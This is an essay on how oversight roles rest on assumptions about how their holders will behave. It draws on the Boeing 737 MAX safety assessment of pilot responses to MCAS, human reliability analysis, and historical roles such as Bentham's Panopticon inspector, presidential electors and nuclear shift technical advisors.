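# Human oversight roles and the behaviour their designers assume

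## What an oversight role is and what it assumes about its holder

In human oversight, a person watches a machine, or other people at work, and steps in when something goes wrong. For example, a radiologist checks brain scans on which an AI tool has marked a possible bleed, or a worker stands by a factory robot with a stop button in reach. Companies and public bodies use overseers where they cannot remove a danger by design, and some laws now require them, including the European Union's AI Act for systems it classes as high-risk. Oversight protects people only if the overseer does what the designers expected.

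An *oversight role* is a post whose holder, the *overseer*, must monitor a system or other people and intervene when something goes wrong. The *role specification* sets out what the overseer must do and with what means. It may be a rule, a manual or the equipment itself. For example, a stop button beside a conveyor belt implies that a worker should stop the belt when something goes wrong. Every specification rests on *behavioural assumptions*, which are claims about how the overseer will act that must be true for the role to give the protection its designers expect.

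Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a working definition of AI oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Often several people share the work. In a hospital, a senior radiologist might audit individual diagnoses while a clinical safety officer watches for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy.

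Oversight is deliberate, so somebody must assign the role, train its holder and give her a place in the organisation. A colleague who happens to glance at the screen is not an overseer, however observant she is. One person can hold two roles. For example, a radiologist may both use a diagnostic tool and report its errors.

Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three levels, each more demanding than the last. In *handover*, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the edge of its competence, so she must already understand the situation when she takes over. In *error detection*, she finds inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. This works only if the errors are detectable, she can detect them, and the available interventions help. In *synergy*, she corrects wrong outputs and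 leaves right ones alone, well enough that she and the AI together do better than either would alone. A specification that reads "a human reviews every output" doesn't state which level is expected, and its writer can easily count on synergy while providing the training and equipment for handover.

### Scripts and roles

Anyone who designs equipment has to guess what its users will be like. In "The De-Scription of Technical Objects", a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), the French sociologist of technology Madeleine Akrich argued that when engineers decide on an object's features, they also assume users with particular skills, tastes and motives, and build those assumptions into the object. She called the result a *script* because, like a film script, it lays out who acts, where, and how.

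Akrich's clearest case is a solar lighting kit, made up of a panel, a battery and a lamp, that a French government agency promoted for poorer countries. To keep people from meddling with it, the designers chose non-standard plugs and watertight batteries and left out a separate switch. They also fixed the length of the wires, since longer ones would have reduced performance. The contractor would visit twice a year, and he forbade owners to call a local electrician, who would know alternating current but not direct current and might connect the equipment the wrong way round. Each choice made sense by the designers' criteria. But people in African villages could not easily fit the kit to rooms of different sizes, could not buy replacement tubes or batteries outside the capital, and often could not reach the only switch, which was on the lamp. Akrich, who had not thought the plugs important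 before she left Paris, concluded that the kit would work only for a docile user.

The designers built their assumption that the villagers would be docile into the hardware and didn't state it in any manual, so someone reading the written rules would never find it. The same can happen with an oversight role. In an earlier essay, *L'analyse socio-technique* (1991), Akrich treats every design decision as a division of work between the object and its surroundings. For example, the designer either assumes that users will limit their own demands on the battery or builds in a regulator that does it for them. An oversight role consists of the work that designers have left to people.

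A script is realistic, in Akrich's sense, only if there are people willing to take on the roles it assigns. On the Polynesian island of Bora-Bora, a gasifier (a plant that makes fuel gas from solid matter) needed people to gather coconut fibre. The islanders preferred better-paid jobs in tourism, which was enough to make the gasifier unusable, whatever its technical merits.

A script, however, covers less than a job does. Schulz-Schaeffer, in *Affordance, Role, and Script as Complementary Concepts of Artefact-User Interaction*, uses the word only for a single course of action, such as separating an egg with a rubber bulb. The user squeezes the bulb, holds its opening over the yolk, releases it, moves it and squeezes again. A *role*, in the sociological sense he adopts, is a bundle of expectations from people in several other positions, and these expectations may conflict. For example, an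 electricity company expects its meters to resist tampering, while customers care more that a meter does not overcharge them. Neither a script nor a role guarantees behaviour, because people can depart from the script or fail to meet the expectations of the role.

An overseer has both a script and a role. Her script may be as short as "if the red light comes on, press the button". Her role also includes what the production manager, the safety officer and her colleagues want from her. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. If the only remedy for an unfair ranking is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, her two tasks conflict, and a designer who has thought only about the script will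 not anticipate this.

Schulz-Schaeffer also argues that a position is stable because several relationships hold it in place, so it does not dissolve when one of its scripts fails. By the same logic, an overseer's post can outlive the activity it was created for. She keeps her title and her place in the organisation chart, and other departments still send her forms to sign, but she has not stopped a fault in years. This is *nominal oversight*, which exists on paper and which people carry out in form without reducing harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that symbolic oversight can create an illusion of control.

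### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers make a related distinction between *work-as-imagined* and *work-as-done*. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) defines work-as-imagined as people's explicit or implicit assumptions about how work should be done, and work-as-done as how people do it, in a single case or routinely. Hollnagel traces the idea to French ergonomics of the 1950s. For an oversight role, the corresponding terms are the *role as designed* and the *role as practised*.

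Hollnagel accepts that designers have to imagine the work they plan, because it lies in the future. The difficulty is that someone who plans another person's work, in another place and at another time, mostly doesn't find out where the plan was wrong, whereas someone who plans her own day finds out by evening and adjusts. The planner must also imagine the conditions under which the work takes place, which Hollnagel calls the "World-as-Imagined". For example, a procedure for a control room may assume two people on shift and a working telephone. Hollnagel concludes that safety management must be based on work as people actually do it.

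Hollnagel also holds that the gap between plan and practice need not be a problem, because conditions vary, people adapt, and the gap is a source of information about the work. This is persuasive for many kinds of work, where the product shows whether the adaptation succeeded. The argument works less well for oversight, because nothing goes wrong on most shifts and the record is then the same whether the overseer watched closely or had stopped looking. The gap can therefore widen for a long time before it yields any of that information.

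### A duty used as a prediction

Hollnagel's definition refers to *assumptions* about how work *should* be done. Akrich, in her chapter in Bijker and Law, writes of innovators inscribing a "vision of (or prediction about) the world". Both phrases combine what ought to happen with what will happen. They seem to describe accurately how designers think, but combining the two causes trouble when a designer relies on a sentence such as "the operator shall remain attentive".

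Read as a duty, the sentence sets a standard for conduct. An operator who dozes off breaches the standard but doesn't make it false, however many others do the same, because it doesn't describe what operators actually do.

The same words can also be read as a prediction of what operators in this post will do, and for what share of the time. Every operator who dozes off is then evidence against it. Observing people in the job, or in a good simulation of it, could provide evidence for the prediction, but the authority of whoever signed the manual could not.

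The sentence can also be read as a hope. The designer would like operators to be attentive but has no particular grounds for expecting it. For example, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to keep people with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make suitable intentions more likely. This is reasonable to try, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a measured effect in a risk calculation.

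It usually takes more than one person to turn an operator's duty into a prediction that the operator will perform it. An engineer finds a hazard that she cannot remove and writes that the operator shall watch for it and stop the machine. An analyst working from her document lists "operator stops the machine" among the safeguards and lowers the estimated risk. A manager reads the lower estimate and approves the design. Each of them acts sensibly given the information they have, but nobody checks whether operators do stop the machine. Assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond entered the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX in a similar way.

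After an accident, people again treat the operator's attentiveness as a duty. She was not attentive, so the fault appears to be hers. Gaube and colleagues note that responsibility can shift in this way from designers and organisations to individual overseers, who become scapegoats. The organisation has then used the requirement that she be attentive twice, first to lower the calculated risk and later to explain why the calculation failed.

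People often do what their job requires, particularly if they must answer for it, so a duty is some evidence of how they will behave. But the size of the effect is unknown until someone measures it, and even its direction is uncertain. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make overseers more attentive in general. They also point out that a duty to file a report after each override may lead an overseer to stop overriding the system when she cannot easily explain her reasons.

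### Four conditions and the questions they raise

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that an overseer would have to meet for the prediction to hold, and they call her effective if and only if she meets all four.

An overseer needs *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not give her this power, and neither does the option to object in a workplace that ignores her objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options. She also needs *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about the system, the risk and the possible interventions to pick an action that helps, though this can fall well short of complete knowledge. She needs *self-control*, the ability to decide on any course of action open to her and carry it through, which she can lose through severe lack of sleep. She also needs *fitting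 intentions*, which means that she must want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests.

On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. They therefore shorten their definition of effectiveness to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

The formula has an uncomfortable consequence for "the operator shall remain attentive". Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting her mind wander. Such an overseer lacks self-control in their sense. It follows that she is not morally responsible for the fault she misses, even if the manual told her to watch for it. So the sentence fails as a prediction, and it also looks doubtful as a duty, because it demands something that a normal person in that chair cannot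 do. (Sterz and colleagues caution that their notion of responsibility is no blueprint for the law, and a court might well see the matter differently.)

One can object that the definition is nearly empty. It requires "sufficient" causal connection, "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions, and knowledge counts as sufficient when it is enough to achieve the overseer's aims. Sterz and colleagues reply that the vagueness is intentional, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different powers and different knowledge. They add that effectiveness comes in degrees, and they leave open how much is enough in a given setting. That seems right, but it means the conditions list what can be missing without telling a designer how often it will be.

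The conditions also do not vary independently. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseers' sense of responsibility for a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and they perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These self-reports do not show that the participants knew less, but they suggest that a designer who removes an overseer's options may also change how well the overseer thinks she understands the situation.

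For a particular post, the conditions amount to whether the overseer notices the fault, is free to act on it, and wants to. Noticing depends on access to information and on the part of self-control that concerns attention. Freedom to act depends on causal power and on the ability to follow a decision through. Wanting to act corresponds to fitting intentions. Gaube and colleagues list willingness as one part of an overseer's capability, next to authority and skill, but it deserves separate treatment because a remedy for missing skill, such as training, may do nothing for a person who knows what to do and would rather not do it.

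Two more questions fall outside the four conditions. The first, raised by Akrich's gasifier, is whether anyone takes up the role at all, because a vacant post has no holder whose knowledge or intentions one could examine. The second is whether the behaviour lasts. Sterz and colleagues' definition describes an overseer in a decision situation, but she may meet every condition in her first week and few of them a year later. They mention one way this can happen, "learned carelessness", in which people learn to stop checking after a long run without bad consequences. They are unsure whether to count it as a loss of self-control or a change of intentions.

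### An invented example

Some arithmetic shows why it matters to ask the questions separately. Suppose that an overseer in a control room supervises delivery robots. All the figures are invented. When a fault occurs, there is a 90% chance that she is attending to the screen. If she is attending, there is an 80% chance that she detects the fault. If she detects it, there is an 85% chance that she is willing to stop the robot. If she is willing, there is a 90% chance that she does so in time. Writing A, D, W and T for attending, detecting, willing and in time, the probability that she stops a fault is

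P(A) × P(D | A) × P(W | A, D) × P(T | A, D, W) = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.55.

She stops about 55% of faults. A reviewer who saw only one of the four figures might well approve the role. Out of 1,000 faults, 100 occur while she is not paying attention, she misses 180 while paying attention, she notices 108 but lets them pass, and she tries to stop 61 too late. If she always acted in time, the total would rise only to 61%. For the role to stop 99% of faults, four equally reliable steps would each have to succeed about 99.75% of the time.

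The percentages can be multiplied because each is conditional on the steps before it. Designers seldom have conditional figures. If the same four numbers came from separate studies, each giving a rate across all faults, the share stopped could be anywhere from 45%, if the different failures never fell on the same fault, to 80%, if they overlapped as much as possible. A second overseer with the same record would raise the share stopped from 55% to about 80%, but only if her failures were independent of her colleague's. Gaube and colleagues give a reason to doubt that independence. They documented the roles in a hiring process with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them.

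The calculation also leaves out robots she stops without cause, which would matter to a designer counting on synergy. It assumes that somebody holds the post and that her behaviour stays constant. If the chance that she is attending fell from 90% to 60% over a quiet year, and nothing else changed, she would stop about 37% of faults. A safety assessment that still used the 55% from her first month would then count 18 faults in every hundred as stopped when nobody had stopped them.

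## How assumed pilot responses entered the Boeing 737 MAX safety assessment

The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX relied on pilots to correct one of its automatic systems if it went wrong, so the pilots oversaw the automation as well as flying the aircraft. The system went wrong on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Neither crew regained control, and 346 people died. Much of the public record of what Boeing had assumed comes from *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate aircraft.

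The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and during early design Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) counteracted this by turning the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and a sensor showed a high angle of attack. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. A single sensor that wrongly read high could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

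### How the pilots' response set the hazard class

A manufacturer must show the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that failures with worse effects are rarer. This usually starts with a *functional hazard assessment*, in which engineers work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft, such as trimming the stabiliser, stopped or acted when it should not. They then classify each failure by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the current classes and the approximate limit on how often failures in each may occur.

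| Class | Effect on the crew | Highest frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 flight hours (for reference only) |
| Major | Significantly more work, or conditions that make the crew less efficient | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Distress or workload so great that the crew may not do their tasks accurately or completely | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Death or incapacitation, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |

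Boeing worked from the previous edition, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988). That edition had no separate "hazardous" class, although Boeing used one. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS movement of the largest possible size, occurring in normal flight, as "major".

A failure's hazard class determined what Boeing had to prove. Under the 1988 guidance, experienced engineering judgement was often enough for a major failure, but a catastrophic one required a very thorough assessment. The FAA also generally would not accept a design in which a single fault could lead to catastrophe. If Boeing had classed the MCAS failure as catastrophic, it would have had great difficulty justifying a system that one faulty sensor could activate.

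The hazard class depended on how the pilots responded. A nose-down movement takes some effort to correct if they act at once, but it can crash the aircraft if they don't. Boeing classed the hazard as "major" because it assumed the pilots would correct the movement in time, so this assumption helped to set the engineering requirements.

FAA guidance allowed a manufacturer to take "credit" for correct action by the crew if they had time for it, could do it without neglecting other safety tasks, and needed no exceptional skill or strength. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, describes how such credit can lower a failure's classification from catastrophic to hazardous, or from hazardous to major.

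The same 1988 guidance stated that calculating the probability of a crew error was not feasible. Once a manufacturer had taken credit for the crew responding correctly, its analysis therefore included no probability that the crew would fail to do so, and in effect treated that probability as zero.

Under the current limits, a major failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. If one crew in a hundred lost control after such a failure, it would cause a crash about once in 10 million flight hours, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To stay within that limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could lose control.

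Boeing told the NTSB that it relied on several assumptions when it assessed MCAS, and that it used them for the flight controls of all its models. The NTSB lists four:

- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the usual way, with no special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
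- The crew follow the memory procedures they have trained in, and so remove or reduce the effects of the failure.

These assumptions matched the FAA's rules on control systems and its flight test guide. The guide's passage on how long a pilot might have to hold a heavy control includes the words "it is assumed that the pilot will take immediate action". In the NTSB's list, the item on memory procedures states that they "shall be followed", which gives the pilots' duty instead of predicting what they will do.

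### What the simulator test left out

Boeing tested how pilots would respond by moving the stabiliser in an engineering flight simulator at the rate and for the length of time that MCAS would. The trim wheel turned, the control column became heavier and the instruments showed the nose going down. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds. Pilots assessed the hazard again in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the same hazard classification.

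On the accident flights, a faulty angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS. The same reading also triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. Boeing had simulated none of these warnings, because it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the stabiliser movement regardless of its cause.

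By leaving out the cause of the stabiliser's movement, Boeing also left out most of the symptoms that would make it difficult for a pilot to choose the right procedure. A pilot has to work out what has gone wrong from everything she sees, hears and feels, and then choose among several procedures. There was some logic to leaving out the cause, because a functional hazard assessment deals with what happens when a function goes wrong, and the stabiliser pushes the nose down in the same way whatever set it moving.

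The omission was avoidable under the rules of the time. FAA regulations already required that the crew be able to understand alerts in all foreseeable conditions, including when several appeared together. The 1988 guidance also directed manufacturers to consider the knock-on effects of a fault shared by several systems.

### What the three crews did

The NTSB examined three flights in which MCAS acted on a false reading. Two were by the same Lion Air aircraft in Indonesia, with different crews.

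The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight landed safely. They countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then turned off the electric trim with two *cutout switches*. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight, with the stick shaker going throughout.

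On the aircraft's next flight, Lion Air 610, the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. The crew trimmed against the nose-down movements. They also extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, but then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement but did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died.

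Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about four months later, killing 157 people. By then the FAA had issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and instructed pilots to set the stabiliser trim switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The crew discussed the switches and, based on the flight data, appear to have used them. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the electric trim was on again. MCAS then moved the stabiliser once more and the nose dropped.

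All three crews did part of what Boeing had assumed by trimming against the movement, but they did not treat the first movement as a runaway stabiliser and carry out the procedure for it. The other alerts probably made that response harder. Boeing had also expected pilots to recognise a *continuous* nose-down movement, whereas the first MCAS movement on each flight lasted nine or ten seconds and then stopped.

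The crew who landed showed that recovery was possible, but they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. They used the cutout switches only after several stabilizer movements, and they reversed that decision once. Three flights are too few to estimate what share of crews would cope.

Robert Sumwalt, then chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, said in a statement (NTSB, 2019) that neither accident crew had responded as Boeing and the regulator expected. He added that the board had not analysed the pilots' actions, which were a matter for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. The board concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots.

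### What the FAA has changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked for a reassessment of the 737 MAX and every other US-certified transport aircraft whose manufacturer had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to uncommanded control movements. The reassessments were to cover all the alerts that could accompany the fault. The NTSB also asked the FAA to warn foreign regulators, develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules, and set and enforce standards for equipment that shows a crew which problem to deal with first. Sumwalt (2019), in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, told the US Senate that Indonesia's final accident report had repeated all seven recommendations and added 25 of its own.

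A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that the processes for determining and validating human responses to failures needed improvement. In 2006 the NTSB criticised safety assessments that left out failures in the interaction between people and systems.

The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020 with revised MCAS software, which compares readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors and moves the stabiliser only once each time that angle becomes high. The following month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, the Act requires the FAA to review and update its requirements and guidance on human factors in the cockpit.

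In August 2024 the FAA amended its regulations in *System Safety Assessments* (2024) to standardise the criteria for assessing aircraft systems, including flight controls, and replaced the 1988 guidance. Under the new guidance, a manufacturer whose analysis depends on the crew should verify that the aircraft gives the indications the analysis relies on, that the crew will recognise them, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. The manufacturer should consult pilots and human factors specialists and consider what happens if the crew act late or not at all. Crew action can still lower the severity of a failure, but it should not replace sound design. The FAA still listed this guidance as active in March 2026.

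The guidance is an improvement, because a manufacturer that followed it would have to produce some evidence about whether pilots would recognise the problem. But it is voluntary, and it calls for confirmation by simulator or other tests only where a complex situation may need it. It also keeps the central feature of the old approach, which lets the analyst treat the corrective action as successfully done if the indications seem recognisable and the workload is not excessive. In 1988 the FAA did not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error, and by 2024 its position had barely changed, as it still did not "currently" consider this feasible.

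### Giving human error a probability

Engineers in some other industries do estimate the probability that a person will fail at a task, using *human reliability analysis*, so that they can combine it with the failure rates of pumps and valves. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

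Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator must notice an alarm and then close the right valve. The analyst splits the task into these steps and looks up a basic error probability for each, say 0.003 for missing the alarm and 0.005 for closing the wrong valve. She then adjusts the figures for conditions such as stress, poor labelling or inexperience. If stress doubles both, the probability that at least one step goes wrong is

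1 − (1 − 0.006) × (1 − 0.010) ≈ 0.016.

Next she considers whether anyone would catch the error. A colleague who overlooks 10% of errors when working independently would reduce the figure to 0.0016. But two people in the same control room share training, instruments and expectations, so THERP has five levels of dependence between them, from zero to complete. At the "high" level, the probability that the colleague also fails is (1 + N)/2, where N is the colleague's probability of failing independently. Here that probability is 0.55, which makes the combined figure about 0.009, more than five times as high as under independence.

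Swain and Guttmann also give a standard curve for diagnosis over time, on which the chance that a control-room team has not diagnosed an abnormal event falls from about 1 in 10 after ten minutes to about 1 in 1,000 after thirty. These figures do not transfer to a cockpit, where the training and signals are different, but an analyst who uses this kind of curve cannot assume that everyone recognises a fault immediately.

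The method is disputed mainly because of its inputs. Serious control-room errors are rare, so many of the handbook's basic probabilities rest on expert judgement. Analysts can also divide the same task differently, choose different adjustments and disagree about dependence. In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave several teams the same task to analyse, and their estimates differed by more than a factor of ten. The method is also weaker at analysing a crew who misunderstand the situation and competently carry out the wrong procedure than at analysing a forgotten step, because the analyst starts from the correct procedure and asks how people might fail to carry it out.

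*Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a review of research for the FAA, found that more specific information, such as a response time in seconds to a particular situation, generalises less well to other situations.

THERP might not have prevented the error in the MCAS assessment. An analyst who imagined only a moving stabiliser would have given pilots a small probability of failing to recognise it, and would have been wrong for the same reason as Boeing. But her figure would not have been zero, so a reviewer could have asked where it came from and how the hazard class would change if it were ten times higher.

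The FAA is understandably cautious about estimates of how likely pilots are to respond correctly, since a designer could use an optimistic estimate to excuse a poor system. But giving full credit for the pilots' response sets that probability at 1, which is more optimistic than any estimate an analyst would be willing to write down.

### How to test an assumed response

Regulators have to assume something about pilots to certify an aircraft, because pilots must fly it after an engine fails and no test can cover every crew on every future flight. If the FAA did not count on pilots to respond to failures, manufacturers would need an automatic response to each one. Those responses could also fail, and MCAS was itself an automatic response to a handling problem.

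Boeing's assumptions had some support, since they agreed with the regulator's guidance and a crew who used the cutout switches landed safely. The weakest part of the assessment was the evidence that pilots would recognise when to use the switches.

A test that starts with the fault would give better evidence. For MCAS, this means feeding a false angle-of-attack reading into the simulator and letting all the resulting alerts appear. That single reading would have produced the important alerts, so the NTSB's request to consider "all possible" alerts is less open-ended here than it sounds.

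The choice of pilots matters too, because someone who knows which fault is coming has an easier task than an airline crew that doesn't. *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), guidance from the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA, treats the use of representative pilots as a core good practice. GAMA's earlier *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) gives a method for predicting crew errors during design and certification.

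Testing a few dozen crews in a simulator would be enough to reveal that many pilots do not recognise a fault in time, but a manufacturer that needs pilots to be as reliable as its hardware has no practical way to show that they are. If 300 crews in a row handle a fault correctly, the failure rate is below about 1 in 100, with 95% confidence. To support the 1 in 10,000 from the earlier calculation, about 30,000 crews in a row would have to succeed.

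## Planned roles that did not develop as intended

The pilots in the two 737 MAX accidents held the role that Boeing had counted on, but they did not respond as it expected. A role can also fail because nobody ever takes it up, or because the people who do, and those around them, turn it into a different job over the years. Better training or clearer alarms may help an overseer who lapses, but they do nothing about an empty post or one whose holder everybody now expects to do something else.

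Such changes usually take years, so history provides better evidence about them than experiments do. Three roles that went wrong in this way are a prison inspector watched by the public, the American presidential elector, and an engineering advisor in nuclear control rooms. The airline pilot who monitors a colleague is a useful comparison because that role did become established.

### A prison inspector watched by the public

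The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham planned the Panopticon, a circular prison, while visiting his brother in Russia in 1786 and 1787. In his own summary, reprinted in *The Panopticon*, the cells are around the edge and the officers are in the centre behind blinds. The prisoners would not be able to see whether anyone was watching, so they would feel "a sort of omnipresence".

This gave the inspector great power, and Bentham saw that somebody would have to watch him too. In *Panopticon*, the letters that set out his plan, Bentham proposed opening the prison to the public. From the centre, any visitor could see the whole building at a glance, including how the staff behaved. Curiosity would bring visitors in even if they didn't care about the prisoners. He expected the inspector's family to keep watch for a similar reason. Living in the central lodge with little else to look at, they would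 watch much as idle people in towns look out of the window.

Bentham therefore assumed very little about anyone's conscience. But he did assume that visitors would keep coming once the novelty had worn off, that they would recognise ill-treatment when they saw it, and that their complaints would have some effect. The building would only make it easier for them to see inside. As further safeguards, Bentham wanted the contractor, who would run the prison for profit, to publish his accounts and to lose money if more prisoners died than expected.

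Bentham's prison was never built, so nobody found out whether his plan would work. Parliament authorised a prison in 1794, and Bentham got as far as arranging contracts and sites. Landowners then objected, ministers delayed, and in 1811 a parliamentary committee rejected the scheme, partly because it opposed letting a contractor run a prison for profit. The government compensated Bentham and built a prison at Millbank, in London, to a different plan.

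The scheme's failure is therefore no evidence that the public would have made poor overseers. Bethlem Hospital in London provides better evidence. Until 1770 it freely let in visitors to look at its mentally ill patients, and they came in large numbers, mostly to be amused. This suggests that Bentham's assumption that people would visit was reasonable, but it gives little reason to think that sightseers would notice neglect or act on it.

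The Panopticon resembles Akrich's gasifier, which relied on islanders to gather coconut fibre, something they never did. In both cases the designer planned the equipment carefully but had less control over whether people would take up the roles around it. Bentham's inspector and visitors had no prison to oversee because ministers did not support the project long enough for it to be built.

### The presidential elector

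American voters choose electors, who then choose the president. Alexander Hamilton defended this arrangement in number 68 of *The Federalist Papers* (1788), a series of essays urging Americans to adopt the new Constitution. He wanted men "most capable of analyzing the qualities adapted to the station" to make the decision in "circumstances favorable to deliberation". The electors would oversee the choice of president and keep unfit candidates out.

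Hamilton also explained what would protect the electors' judgement. They would meet in their separate states, where no single crowd or faction could influence them all at once. They would hold the post only for this task, leaving little time to bribe them, and federal officeholders could not serve. These precautions dealt with pressure on electors after their appointment. They didn't stop a candidate for elector from promising his vote beforehand, which would leave him nothing to deliberate about.

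Such promises became normal almost immediately. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020) traces them to 1796, the first contested presidential election, when would-be electors declared their support for one party's candidate or the other's. That year Samuel Miles, whom Pennsylvanians had chosen as a supporter of John Adams, voted for Thomas Jefferson. A voter complained in a newspaper that he had chosen Miles "to act, not to think".

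That voter had a clear idea of the elector's job, nearly the opposite of Hamilton's. Once national parties existed, a party that nominated independent-minded electors gained nothing and would lose votes to a rival whose electors all voted together. Voters wanted to choose a president themselves. The role, in Schulz-Schaeffer's sociological sense, changed because the expectations that made it up changed, while the formal post stayed much the same.

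The electors in *Chiafalo* had promised to vote for Hillary Clinton in 2016 but voted for Colin Powell instead, hoping to start a movement that would deny Donald Trump a majority. Washington State fined three of them $1,000 each. All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fines, although Clarence Thomas did so on different grounds. The Court described a "longstanding tradition in which electors are not free agents".

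In her opinion for the court, Justice Elena Kagan also points out that even if the founders shared Hamilton's hopes, they did not write the elector's discretion into the Constitution. They could have done so, since Maryland and Kentucky used electors to fill some state offices and required them to swear to choose the people they judged best qualified. Because the federal rules for the role never included Hamilton's assumption about how electors would behave, an elector who wanted to rely on it in court could cite only Hamilton's essay.

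Such an oath probably would not have preserved the role. It would have given electors a better legal defence, but parties would still have looked for reliable people, and an elector can sincerely believe that her own party's candidate is the best qualified. The role had largely changed before any state punished an elector for breaking a promise. By the court's count, electors have cast about 180 votes against their pledges for president or vice-president, out of more than 23,000. More than a third of those came in 1872, after a candidate had died, and the rest amount to about half of one percent of all the votes counted. Electors today very reliably vote as pledged, but they no longer serve as a form of oversight.

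### The shift technical advisor

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply. The leak continued for more than two hours, until someone closed a second valve at the suggestion of a supervisor who had just arrived. By then part of the reactor core was melting.

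Later that year a task force at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended putting a *shift technical advisor* on every shift, and the NRC listed the post among its short-term lessons from the accident. The advisor would be an engineer trained in how reactors behave in accidents. A 1981 NRC circular describes his main duties as giving "technical and engineering advice in assuring safe operations of the plant". He was to review abnormal events as they happened and tell the shift supervisor how serious they were.

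This could help in an accident only if the advisor knew the current state of the plant and was free of other work when something went wrong. The supervisor, who usually had more experience of running a reactor, also had to take his advice seriously, and good engineers had to want a job that consisted largely of waiting.

The same circular reported, after an investigation, that plants were not using the post "to the extent envisioned". By 1984 the NRC was preparing to let plants give the advisor's functions to a licensed senior operator, who could be the shift supervisor or an assistant. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, supported the option. The committee had endorsed a similar proposal in an earlier letter to the NRC, while acknowledging that it moved away from having an advisor independent of the operating staff.

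The committee's members disagreed about what would be lost, and the correspondence preserved by the NRC (1984) includes both sides. Jesse Ebersole wanted to keep a separate advisor. He conceded that some of the new and inexperienced advisors might do more harm than good in a control room, but he thought a person outside the crew could see what the crew missed. He cited the Air Florida jet that crashed into Washington's 14th Street Bridge in 1982 after taking off with ice on its wings, an accident he believed a third person in the cockpit would have prevented.

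David Ward thought a separate engineer would be a "back-seat driver" in an emergency. He wanted the shift supervisor, who already had authority over the crew, to have the engineering knowledge, with further engineers on call. The NRC's staff accepted that someone in the combined role would find it harder to keep a "diverse" perspective, but expected that person's operating experience and greater acceptance by the crew to make up for this.

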